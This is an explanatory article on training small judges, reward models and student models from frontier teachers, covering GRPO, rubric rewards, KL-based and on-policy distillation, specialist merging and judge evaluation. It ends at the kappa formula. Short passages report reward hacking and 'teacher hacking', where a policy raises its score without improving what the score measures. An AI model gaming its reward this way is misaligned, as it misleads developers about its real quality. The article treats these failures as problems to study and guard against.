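# Using a frontier model to train smaller judges, reward models and other training tools

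## Teachers, judges and reward models: the parts of the training loop

A large language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, reason through problems and refuse harmful requests. This later stage, post-training, requires judging the quality of perhaps millions of answers. People once made most of those judgements, but other models now make many of them. A developer can use a frontier model (one of the most capable models available at the time) to train smaller, cheaper models that grade answers, supply rewards, filter data or draft text. A model trained from a stronger one to do one of these jobs is a derived model.

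### One step of reinforcement learning

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a set of about 20,000 questions for training models on medical reasoning in *Rubrics as Rewards*. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 50-year-old man weighing 65 kg should receive in the first four hours of treatment for severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but correcting the whole deficit quickly is risky, so the reference answer is about 150. A program that searched answers for "150" would be an unreliable grader, because an answer can contain that number even if its reasoning would harm the patient.

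Their training method was reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts, receives scores and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The model in training is the policy. One step of their set-up runs as follows:

1. The training software gives the policy a prompt, such as the bicarbonate question.
2. The policy writes 16 separate answers. They differ because the software draws each token at random from the policy's probabilities. Each complete answer is a rollout.
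3. A second model, in this case OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, scores every answer against a checklist.
4. The training algorithm changes the policy's weights, the numbers inside the network, so that the better-scoring answers become more probable and the worse-scoring ones less so.

The software then repeats the cycle with other questions. The policy receives only the scores, so it learns to produce whatever the scoring model rewards, whether or not the reward is justified.

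The checklist in step 3 is a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for scoring an answer. The rubric for the bicarbonate question has seven criteria. Two are essential (apply the formula correctly, and recommend about 150 milliequivalents over four hours). Three are important, including an explanation of why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first. One is optional, and the last covers the pitfall of failing to mention the danger of overcorrection.

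In one version of the method, the scoring model answers yes or no for each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights at 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall, so the weights in this rubric add up to 5.3. An answer that applies the formula and uses the patient's data correctly, but tells the doctor to give all 780 milliequivalents and meets no other criterion, scores 1.7 out of 5.3, or 0.32. An answer that misses only the optional point scores 0.94. In a second version, the scoring model reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. This version produced stronger policies in their tests.

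### How GRPO compares answers

A reward of 0.32 could be the best of 16 attempts at a hard question or the worst of 16 at an easy one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that Gunjal and colleagues used, therefore compares each answer with the whole group of answers to the same question. It calculates an answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the answer's score, then dividing the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread.

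For example, if four answers score 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.28. The best answer gets an advantage of about +1.4, the worst gets about −1.4, and the middle two get zero. The update raises the probability of every token in the best answer and lowers the probability of every token in the worst, including those in any good sentences it contains. Two mechanisms keep the policy from changing too abruptly. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain by changing an answer's probability, and a penalty grows as the policy moves away from a reference copy of itself.

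GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a language model for mathematics by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The older standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs an additional network, the value model, to predict the reward. The value model is typically about as large as the policy, so GRPO saves a good deal of memory and computation by using the group's average reward instead.

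Scoring errors do damage in GRPO when they favour some answers in a group over others, for instance by giving extra credit for length. If a judge marks every answer to a question 0.2 too high, the average also rises by 0.2 and the advantages do not change. A judge that cannot tell the answers apart is no use either. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that when all the answers in a group receive the same reward, the advantage becomes zero divided by zero and the group carries no information about which answer to prefer. A judge's ability to rank several answers to one question therefore matters more for GRPO than its average accuracy.

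### Why scoring is a bottleneck

Some tasks have answers that can be checked automatically. The main run that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes lasted 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, for a total of about 5.3 million answers to score. Scoring that many was practical because the questions came from areas such as mathematics and programming, where a program can compare the final result with a known solution or run the code against test cases. Researchers call training with such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

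Most tasks people give a language model have no such check. No program can certify that an essay is well argued or that medical advice is safe and complete. Even where a check exists, it can be incomplete. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, notes that a right-or-wrong reward does not measure the quality of the reasoning behind a final answer.

Having people score this many answers would be impractical. In *Lecture 7* of his course on post-training, Lambert estimates that one human preference label costs $1 to $10 or more, so labels for 5.3 million answers would cost more than $5 million. Training would also have to wait while people read the answers, because the current policy generates them at each step and nobody can label them in advance.

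A frontier model can give feedback in place of people, and Lambert puts the cost of AI feedback at under one cent per prompt. But the number of calls grows quickly. The medical dataset of Gunjal and colleagues has 20,166 questions with an average of 7.5 criteria each. With 16 answers per question, checking every criterion separately takes about 2.4 million judgements for one pass through the data. Comparing answers in pairs also takes many calls, because 16 answers form 120 pairs.

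Measured runs also show how a large judge slows training. *DecomposeRL* (2026), which trains a model to verify claims by breaking them into questions, used a 32-billion-parameter judge that occupied one of the run's two processors, and the run took 120 hours. A comparable run with eight small trained judges of 400 million parameters each took 48 hours on one processor, not counting the time spent training the judges. Average accuracy on the kind of task the method was designed for fell from 86.3 to 85.8. This is only one task, and a 32-billion-parameter judge is well short of a frontier model, but the comparison gives an idea of why developers want smaller judges.

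### Judges, reward models, teachers and students

A judge is a language model that scores or compares answers. It can be a general-purpose model with suitable instructions or a model trained only to judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described three ways to use one: ask it which of two answers is better, ask it to score a single answer, or give it a reference solution and ask it to grade an answer against that.

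A reward model produces the score that training pushes the policy to increase. The traditional kind is a language model with an added output layer that produces one number and no explanation. A generative reward model writes a critique before it gives its verdict. A judge whose scores feed into training is also a reward model, as gpt-4o-mini was with the bicarbonate question. The field uses the two terms loosely, and *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses "LLM-judge" for both. The distinction still matters because training tunes the policy's answers to raise a reward model's score, which doesn't happen with a judge that only ranks finished models.

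The teacher is the model whose outputs, probabilities or judgements another model, the student, learns from. When training DeepSeek-R1, for example, DeepSeek had its earlier model DeepSeek-V3 compare pairs of answers to general questions without a checkable answer. It showed DeepSeek-V3 each pair four times, with the answers in random order, averaged the four judgements and kept only the pairs with a clear difference. DeepSeek used the resulting 66,000 pairs to train a reward model for helpfulness, so DeepSeek-V3 was the teacher and the reward model was the student. This student had the same architecture as DeepSeek-R1, so a student need not be small, although the usual reason to train one is to save money.

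*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a more recent example, a judge trained to extend reinforcement learning beyond tasks with checkable answers. The judge writes out a verdict instead of giving only a number. The paper compares the judge with model-generated labels and acknowledges that it has not been validated against human preferences in Indic languages. This matters because a student can agree closely with its teacher and still disagree with the people whose preferences both are supposed to represent.

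### Two meanings of distillation

Distillation is the general name for training a student on what a teacher supplies, but people use the word for two different procedures.

In distillation in the technical sense, the student learns to match the teacher's full set of probabilities. Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper* gives the example of an image model that assigns a picture a 30% chance of showing a dog, 20% a cat, 5% a cow and 0.5% a car. The student can learn from these probabilities that dogs look a lot like cats and hardly at all like cars, which it couldn't learn from the label "dog" alone. A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each position in a text, and a student can learn from all of them.

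In the everyday sense of distillation, the student trains on text that the teacher has written. At each position, it sees the chosen token but gets no information about the alternatives. Lambert treats this as today's colloquial meaning, the one people use when they claim that one company's model "distils" from another's. Matching the teacher's probabilities requires access to its internals, while anyone who can send prompts to a model can collect its answers. Judges and reward models may learn only the teacher's preference for one answer over another.

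### From compressed networks to AI feedback

Distillation was originally meant to make models cheaper to run. Rich Caruana and his collaborators had shown that a single small model could acquire the knowledge of a large ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) developed the idea and named it distillation. On a standard test of handwritten digits, the paper's large network made 67 errors and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's probabilities, it made 74.

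In another trial they removed every example of the digit 3 from the student's training data. After they corrected the student's bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test. The probabilities the teacher gave for images of other digits had carried enough information about what a three looks like. Developers later applied the method to language models. In 2019 they distilled Google's BERT, which the company used to help interpret web searches, into the smaller DistilBERT.

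In 2022, researchers began copying a model's judgement as well as its answers. Training on human feedback typically required tens of thousands of human preference labels. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced the human labels for harmlessness with a model's own comparisons, guided by about ten written principles, and trained a preference model on the results. They kept human labels for helpfulness.

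A year later Zheng and colleagues tested how far such judgements could be trusted more generally by asking whether GPT-4 could substitute for human evaluation, which they described as "exceptionally slow and costly". GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. Lambert thinks models first became reliable judges with GPT-4's generation, and regards its predecessor, GPT-3.5, as too unreliable for the work. Once strong models could judge reliably, it became worthwhile to train cheaper models to reproduce their judgements.

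### Two claims about derived models

The case for building training tools out of a frontier model depends partly on the claim that small derived models can replace their teacher in repeated work with little loss of quality. The result from DecomposeRL suggests that they can. But Lambert observes that dedicated judge models are not widely adopted in the training recipes that developers have documented. He explains that frontier models already judge well, so a developer rarely needs a separate judge unless the task involves private data. DeepSeek found that reward models invite reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without improving what the score is meant to measure, so it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in its final stage of reinforcement learning. A small judge therefore has to match its teacher on a fixed set of test answers and also judge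 reliably the unusual answers that a policy produces after thousands of updates aimed at raising its score from that judge.

The other claim is that a better teacher improves every model derived from it. If so, one advance at the frontier would improve the judges, reward models and data filters together, and those would help train the next frontier model. Bai and colleagues expressed a similar hope in 2022, but said AI supervision could keep up with stronger systems only if the supervisor's capability grew in proportion to theirs and the supervisor stayed aligned with its developers' goals. A small student may lack the capacity to learn what a better teacher knows. And since a student learns from the teacher's judgements with no indication of which are mistaken, it can pick up the teacher's errors as well as its improvements.

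## How a large model's behaviour is passed to a smaller one

A smaller model (the student) can imitate text that a larger model (the teacher) wrote, learn to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token, or write its own text for the teacher to score. These methods need different levels of access to the teacher and fail in different ways. Developers can use all three to build judges and reward models as well as general-purpose models, although most published measurements come from mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

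### Fine-tuning on the teacher's text

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples. To distil a model this way, a developer sends prompts to the teacher, collects its answers, usually discards those that fail a check, and trains the student to predict the remaining answers one token at a time. Each update raises the probability of the token the teacher wrote, and the change is largest where the student had given that token a low probability. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that DeepSeek used this method to pass DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on to smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families.

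The method needs only the teacher's answers, so it works even when the teacher's owner keeps the weights private or when the two models divide text into tokens differently.

A smaller model learns quickly from a stronger model's answers at first, but further gains take much more data. In *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 400,000 prompts with answers from a stronger reasoning model. The smaller model then scored 60% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. After the first 50,000 to 100,000 prompts, its score had risen roughly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. From that trend, the company estimated that reaching 70% would take about 2 million prompts, five times as many as it had used.

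A student model trained only on its teacher's solutions gets little practice in continuing from a bad step, because the teacher's steps are mostly sound. When the student works alone, it has to continue from whatever it has written, including its mistakes.

A student model's mistakes add up over a long answer. If the student has a 1 in 1,000 chance at each token of making an error that the teacher would never make, a solution of 2,000 tokens has an 86% chance of containing at least one. After the first error, the text is unlike the training data, so further errors become more likely. Thinking Machines Lab compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions that a beginner gets into.

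### Matching the teacher's probabilities

To train a student on the teacher's probabilities, as Hinton and colleagues did with handwritten digits, a developer needs a measure of how far the student's own probabilities are from the teacher's. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which comes in two directions. If p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and q(v) is the student's, then at each position in the text:

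Forward KL = Σ p(v) × ln( p(v) / q(v) )

Reverse KL = Σ q(v) × ln( q(v) / p(v) )

Both sums run over every token in the vocabulary, and both are zero when the student matches the teacher exactly and positive otherwise. Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it is large when the student gives little probability to tokens the teacher often produces. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, so it is large when the student often produces tokens the teacher almost never would.

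A student with enough capacity could bring both to zero, so the choice matters most for a student too small to copy everything. For example, an algebra problem might have two good solutions, one that begins "Factor" and one that begins "Complete" (the square). The teacher gives each of these tokens a probability of 0.49 and gives a bad opening, "Guess", 0.02. Suppose a small student can't reproduce these probabilities and can learn only one of the two approximations below.

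| Student | "Factor" | "Complete" | "Guess" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Concentrated | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.48 |

Training on forward KL selects the spread-out student. The concentrated student does badly because it has nearly dropped "Complete", which the teacher writes about half the time. This token alone adds 0.49 × ln(0.49/0.05), or 1.12, to its total, though negative terms bring that total down to 0.80. Training on reverse KL selects the concentrated student. The spread-out student puts a third of its probability on "Guess", which adds 0.94 to its total, while the concentrated student is penalised much less for dropping a good method.

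In practice, the first student covers everything the teacher might do but also produces a lot that the teacher wouldn't. The second mostly does one thing well and loses variety, a tendency researchers call mode-seeking. Mode-seeking is often better for a student that has to solve problems, since one reliable method is enough, but it is less suitable for a model that drafts varied text.

Fine-tuning on text sampled from the teacher is also a form of forward KL training. The samples give an unbiased estimate of the teacher's probabilities, so with enough of them, fine-tuning has the same target as training on the full probabilities, though training on the full probabilities needs much less text.

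To train a smaller model on the teacher's token probabilities, the developer needs the teacher's weights or a service that reports probabilities, and in the simplest version both models must use the same vocabulary. The amount of data is also a problem, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one answer of 10,000 tokens has a billion probabilities. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on DeepSeek's newer family of models, describes training software that instead stores the output of the teacher's last internal layer and reconstructs the probabilities when it needs them.

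Keeping only the most likely tokens takes fewer computing resources. *Micius-Flash* (2026), which describes a small model for engineering work, uses forward KL with the teacher's top 32 tokens and groups the rest into a single "tail". Hugging Face's *distilling 100b models 40x faster with trl* explains that forward KL uses the tokens the teacher ranks highest, while reverse KL uses those the student ranks highest.

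The teacher's probabilities give the student richer information, but if the developer compares the two models' probabilities only on text that the teacher wrote, the student still gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes.

### Scoring the student's own text

On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write. In the version that Thinking Machines Lab describes, one step of training runs as follows:

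1. The student writes an answer to a prompt, and the training software records the probability it gave to each token.
2. The teacher reads the answer in a single pass and supplies its own probability for each of those tokens.
3. The software scores each token by subtracting the logarithm of the student's probability from the logarithm of the teacher's.
4. The update makes tokens with positive scores more probable and tokens with negative scores less so.

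For example, if the student gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.06, the score is ln(0.06/0.6), or about −2.3. If the two probabilities are equal, the score is zero. The average score over the tokens the student might write is the negative of the reverse KL, so raising it brings the student closer to the teacher in the situations the student actually gets into.

In one of the company's examples, the correct answer to a question about ice cubes in a frying pan is zero, because they melt. A student model with 4 billion parameters treated the question as plain arithmetic and got it wrong. A teacher model with 235 billion parameters gave its heaviest penalties to the tokens that began the misleading lines of reasoning. It gave no penalty to the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from that reasoning.

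Ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward for the final answer can't show which step made the ice-cube answer wrong. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so the student learns which steps are good only over many attempts, as those steps turn up more often in successful answers than in failed ones. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information per answer, while the information from scoring every token grows with the answer's length. The teacher's scores also remain useful when every answer in a group is wrong and GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from.

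Each step also takes fairly little compute, because the small student model generates the text, which is the slow part, and the large teacher model only scores it. The teacher can score an unfinished answer, so the student doesn't have to complete each one.

However, the teacher has to score text it did not write, so a service that returns only finished answers cannot be used as the teacher. In the standard set-up, this scoring continues throughout training. The student also has to generate new text at every step. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) notes that for agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions and responds to the results, this means keeping a live environment running during training. Training on a teacher's recorded answers does not require one.

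On-policy distillation also has a limitation: the teacher scores only what the student writes, so its scores can't guide the student to a good approach it never tries. Developers therefore often train the student on a teacher's text first, which can introduce new approaches, and switch to on-policy distillation once the student produces reasonable attempts. Even then, some attempts are unsuitable for training. *M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026), a recipe for training models that reason about images and text, excludes answers cut off at the limit of 16,384 tokens, because the teacher's scores on them would push the student towards text that no finished answer contains.

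### How much computation it saves

The most widely cited figure comes from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Alibaba's Qwen team took a model with 8 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on text from larger models, and trained one copy further with reinforcement learning and another with on-policy distillation. The teacher models Qwen used for on-policy distillation had 32 billion or 235 billion parameters. Both methods used only mathematics and programming questions.

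| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning in a tenth of the GPU hours (one GPU hour is one graphics processor working for an hour). With 64 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the starting model solved 90.0% of the problems at least once. Reinforcement learning left that figure unchanged, while distillation raised it to 93.3%. This suggests that reinforcement learning mainly made the student more reliable on problems it could already solve, while distillation enabled it to solve some new ones.

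However, this comparison leaves out the teacher's training. Qwen's largest models had been through four stages of post-training of their own, and the 1,800 hours cover only the last stage of training one student. A developer that has to build a frontier model anyway, or wants several students from it, can disregard much of the teacher's training, but one with no suitable teacher has to count it.

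Thinking Machines Lab tried to reproduce the result with its own student, the one that had reached 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation raised its score to 70% in about 150 steps, using about 77,000 prompts. The company estimated that this took 9 times less computation than further fine-tuning on existing text, or about 30 times less if the teacher has to write that text first. Both figures use the estimate of 2 million prompts for fine-tuning as their baseline, and nobody ran that training. For the distillation, the company counted the computation of a teacher with 32 billion parameters but used one with 8 billion, which worked slightly better, so its accounting understates the saving.

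The company ran a cleaner experiment that isolated the effect of scoring every token. It trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with reinforcement learning, then used the result as a teacher for a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B-Base. The distilled copy reached the teacher's level in fewer than 10 updates, whereas reinforcement learning had taken 70. Because distillation also used smaller batches and shorter answers, it took 50 to 100 times less computation in total.

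But the teacher in that experiment had already been trained with reinforcement learning, which took computation of its own. The company interprets the result to mean that reinforcement learning uses most of its computation to search for a good strategy, while distillation copies the strategy that the search found. Distillation therefore saves computation when some model already has the skill to be passed on. This is usually the case when a developer makes a small judge from a frontier model, but these figures aren't evidence that distillation can create new abilities with little computation.

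### Merging several specialists into one model

In 2026, many developers of large models adopted on-policy distillation for a different purpose, to keep a model from losing ability in one area as it gains in another. This often happens when a model goes through reinforcement learning in several areas. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, and the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) both call it the "see-saw" effect. Both reports describe training a separate specialist for each area and then distilling all the specialists into a single student, a method Xiaomi named multi-teacher on-policy distillation.

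Xiaomi first fine-tuned a general model on a wide range of instructions. It then used reinforcement learning to train separate teachers for areas such as mathematical reasoning, coding, web search and safety. In the last stage, the student wrote answers to prompts from all these areas, and the software sent each answer to the teacher for its area. Xiaomi can add an ordinary reward to the teacher's score, so that the advantage for each token becomes:

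ln( teacher's probability / student's probability ) + α × outcome advantage

The outcome advantage is the same for every token in the answer, as in GRPO, and the constant α sets its weight. Training a student only to imitate its teacher gives it no reward for doing better than the teacher. Adding the outcome reward lets the student also learn from successful answers to which the teacher would assign a low probability.

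Xiaomi's results show how much of each specialist's skill survived:

| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

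The student beat its best teacher on 8 of the 12 benchmarks Xiaomi tested, mostly by small margins. But it recovered less than a third of the specialist's lead in web research, and its creative writing was worse than before the merger. The report's claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance "across all domains" is therefore overstated.

*DeepSeek-V4* reports a larger version of this method, with more than ten teachers. DeepSeek used to finish training with a round of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks, but replaced that round entirely with on-policy distillation. It trains each teacher as a specialist, first by fine-tuning and then with GRPO. The student minimises a weighted sum of the reverse KL divergences to the teachers.

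DeepSeek also calculates the reverse KL over the whole vocabulary, whereas the four-step procedure above uses only the token that the student wrote. In the algebra example, "Factor" and "Complete" each score about +0.39 for the spread-out student, and "Guess" scores −2.81. The average is −0.68, but a single sample gives either about +0.39 or −2.81. DeepSeek found that estimates from single tokens vary so much that they often make training unstable.

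The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 250 billion parameters that learned from twelve specialists, using their probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. The software sends each prompt to only one teacher, so adding teachers did not increase the computation per batch. *Motif 3* (2026) reports a merger of seven specialists that used only the probability of the sampled token, although the developers' software could handle the full vocabulary. They also left out rewards for correct answers. Neither report directly compares full-vocabulary and sampled-token scores, so it is hard to say how much the extra engineering for the full vocabulary helps.

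The teachers in these mergers are usually no larger than the student. Hugging Face observes that most of them start from the same base model as the student and differ only in their specialised training. It lists NVIDIA's flagship model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, as an example of the method, with more than ten specialists. So although on-policy distillation is now common in frontier training, much of the evidence for it is about combining the skills of models of the same size. Qwen's results are more relevant to building a small judge.

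It is also unclear how much of the benefit in these mergers comes from training on the student's own text. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites work in which carefully tuned distillation on the teachers' text did just as well, and in which averaging the specialists' weights recovered most of the gains. In its own experiments with models that handle images and text, a weighted combination of the specialists closed 67% of the gap between the base model and its teachers before any distillation. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on the specialists' correct answers can recover most of the gain when the specialists have stayed close to the student, but it studies specialists that have moved far from the student.

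On-policy distillation can also work poorly when the teacher and student are less alike. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) found that it sometimes failed to recover a specialist's abilities, and that the student's starting weights strongly affected the result. The paper proposes starting from an average of the specialists' weights, then adding more of a specialist's weights during training whenever the student falls behind in that specialist's area.

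### A model as its own teacher

A teacher can also be a version of the student, a method called self-distillation. This is useful when new training has damaged an old skill. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on its internal documents to make a company assistant. Training on the documents alone raised the model's score on questions about the company from 18% to 43%, but lowered its score on an instruction-following test from 85% to 45%. Adding ordinary conversations to the training data helped, though no mixture kept the original performance. The lab then took a model trained on 70% documents and 30% conversation, and distilled the original Qwen3-8B back into it. Its instruction-following score rose from 79% to 83%, and its score on company questions from 36% to 41%.

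Frontier developers also use earlier versions of their models as teachers. According to Hugging Face, GLM-5's training ends with a distillation stage that restores abilities lost during successive rounds of reinforcement learning. *Branch and Consolidate* reports that NVIDIA uses an earlier version of Nemotron 3 Ultra as the teacher in areas that none of its specialists cover.

When Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on answers the model had written itself, its instruction-following got worse. The company suggests that any finite batch of text differs slightly from the model's true probabilities, so each update shifts the model a little. As these shifts add up, the remaining text no longer matches what the model would now write. On-policy distillation avoids this because the student keeps writing new text and the teacher stays fixed.

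A self-teacher can also be given information that the student lacks. Hugging Face describes how the software company Cursor adds a hint about the desired behaviour to the prompt of its coding model, Composer 2.5. The version with the hint then teaches the version without it, until the model behaves as desired without the hint. A teacher might also see the solution to a problem, but the benefit can be small. *Beyond the Last Loop* (Zhang, 2026) tested this on a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 61.15% to 61.77%, compared with 62.32% for GRPO.

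Zhang's own method did better, at 64.20%. The model passes each token through the same layers four times. His method creates a teacher by taking the change in the model's predictions between the first and last pass and extending it a little further, and it keeps the reward for correct answers. He ran each method only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. His analysis also identifies a danger in teaching a model from itself. Rebuilding the teacher after every round of learning would multiply the same change by 1.5 each time, making it more than seven times as large after five rounds. He therefore keeps the teacher fixed until the student has nearly caught up.

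### When the teacher is too strong, or wrong

A small model may end up worse after learning from a stronger teacher than from a weaker one, because it may lack the capacity to represent what the stronger teacher knows. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Thinking Machines Lab got slightly better results with the smaller of two teachers, which is consistent with a capacity gap, but the company did not investigate the cause.

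In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained many pairs of teachers and students and fitted a formula that predicts the student's error from its size, the amount of text it trains on and the teacher's error. The teacher's size affects the student only through how well the teacher predicts text. As the teacher improves, the student improves up to a point and can then get worse. Busbridge and colleagues attribute this to a difference in overall learning ability between teacher and student, so parameter counts alone are not enough to predict when the student will start to get worse.

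They also found that distillation beats ordinary training if a suitable teacher already exists or will be used for many students, but only up to a certain amount of computation, which grows with the size of the student. If a developer needs just one student and would have to train a teacher for it, ordinary training is generally better. These results concern the first stage of training, in which models learn to predict general text, and the thresholds could well be different for a judge or for on-policy distillation.

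The teacher's own errors set another limit. In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) asked whether a student could get closer to its teacher while getting further from what the teacher is supposed to represent. They used one model as the "oracle", whose behaviour they defined as correct. They distilled a teacher from the oracle and then a student from the teacher, so they could measure the student's distance from both the teacher and the oracle.

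When the student trained repeatedly on a fixed set of text, it kept getting closer to the teacher but eventually began to move away from the oracle. Tiapkin and colleagues call this teacher hacking, by analogy with reward hacking. Generating new text during training largely prevented it, and they identified the diversity of the data as the main reason. On-policy distillation already generates new text during training, so it has this protection as long as its prompts are varied enough.

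Thinking Machines Lab describes reverse KL as "unhackable" because a low value always means that the student is doing what the teacher would probably do. This guarantees only agreement with the teacher, so if the teacher prefers long answers or accepts a common misconception, the student must do the same to reach a reverse KL of zero.

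## Small judges for evaluating model outputs

A small judge can agree with its teacher and still be wrong, so a developer has to compare its verdicts with human verdicts as well as with the teacher's. The right test depends on the kind of verdict the judge gives.

In a single rating, the judge scores one answer, for instance from 1 to 5. In a pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two answers to the same question. In a classification, it decides whether an answer meets a requirement, such as sticking to the facts in a source document. Pairwise comparison doesn't require defining what separates a 3 from a 4, but the better of two answers may still be bad, and comparing every pair takes far more calls to the judge than rating each answer. Pass/fail classification suits a developer who only wants to throw out unusable training data.

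### How developers build a judge

Two papers from Salesforce, the software company, describe the usual procedure in detail. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, trained general-purpose judges that give all three kinds of verdict. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges to compare answers to mathematics and general-knowledge questions. The steps are:

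1. The developer collects questions and has several models answer them. Singh and colleagues drew 20 answers per question from each model, with varying amounts of randomness, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. Both answers in a pair came from the same model, so the judge couldn't do well just by recognising a better model's style.
2. The teacher reads each pair (or single answer) along with the criteria, writes a critique and gives a verdict. It does this several times, because its verdicts vary. Wang and colleagues took 20 evaluations per item from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, while Singh and colleagues used GPT-4o.
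3. The developer compares each verdict with a trusted label, such as a known solution or an existing human judgement. Critiques that end in the right verdict become good examples, and the others become bad ones.
4. The student trains on the examples. Ordinary fine-tuning uses only the good ones. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of good and bad examples, and makes the good one more probable relative to the bad one than it was in a frozen copy of the starting model.
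5. The developer tests the student on questions and answers that were not in the training data.

The filter in step 3 is the procedure's main protection against the teacher's errors. If the labels come from the teacher, its errors go into the training data. The filter also keeps critiques that reach the right verdict for a bad reason, which happens often in pairwise comparison because a guess is right half the time.

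The mix of training examples matters too. Of the 680,000 training pairs Wang and colleagues used, 70% contained critiques with verdicts. Only a few words of a long critique decide the verdict, so another 15% contained verdicts alone, to train the verdict more directly. In the remaining 15%, the student read the evaluation and had to reconstruct the original answer.

Training a judge on too many labels without critiques can make it worse. In *CompassJudger-1*, Cao, Lam and colleagues (2024) varied the share of preference data in the training set, most of which had labels but no critiques. When they raised the share from 66% to 83%, their 7-billion-parameter judge scored about the same on RewardBench, a standard test of picking the better answer, but its score fell from 0.697 to 0.438 on a broader test that also required set output formats. They also replaced old labels from models such as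 ChatGPT with new ones from the stronger Qwen2.5-72B, and balanced the topics so that the most common ones did not dominate.

Wang and colleagues compared their finished judges with GPT-4o, a leading model when they began the work:

| Kind of verdict | Measure | GPT-4o | 8B judge | 70B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Accuracy, average of 7 tests | 76.8% | 80.9% | 84.3% |
| Single rating | Correlation with reference scores, 4 tests | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
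| Classification | Accuracy, average of 2 tests | 85.5% | 85.4% | 85.6% |

The 8-billion-parameter judge was better than GPT-4o at comparing answers, equal to it at classification and worse at rating. About half of its lead in comparing answers came from one test, PreferenceBench, which resembles some of its training data. A developer who needs ratings should therefore not choose a judge because of how well it compares answers.

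### Why raw agreement can mislead

Suppose an evaluator is choosing between two small judges and tests how well each reproduces a stronger model's pass-or-fail verdicts on 100 answers. The stronger model, called the reference judge, passes 90 and fails 10.

| Small judge | Passes, of the 90 the reference passed | Fails, of the 10 the reference failed | Raw agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
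|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0 | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| B | 82 | 8 | 90% | 77.2% | 0.56 |

Judge A passes everything, so it is useless, yet its raw agreement is the same as judge B's. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

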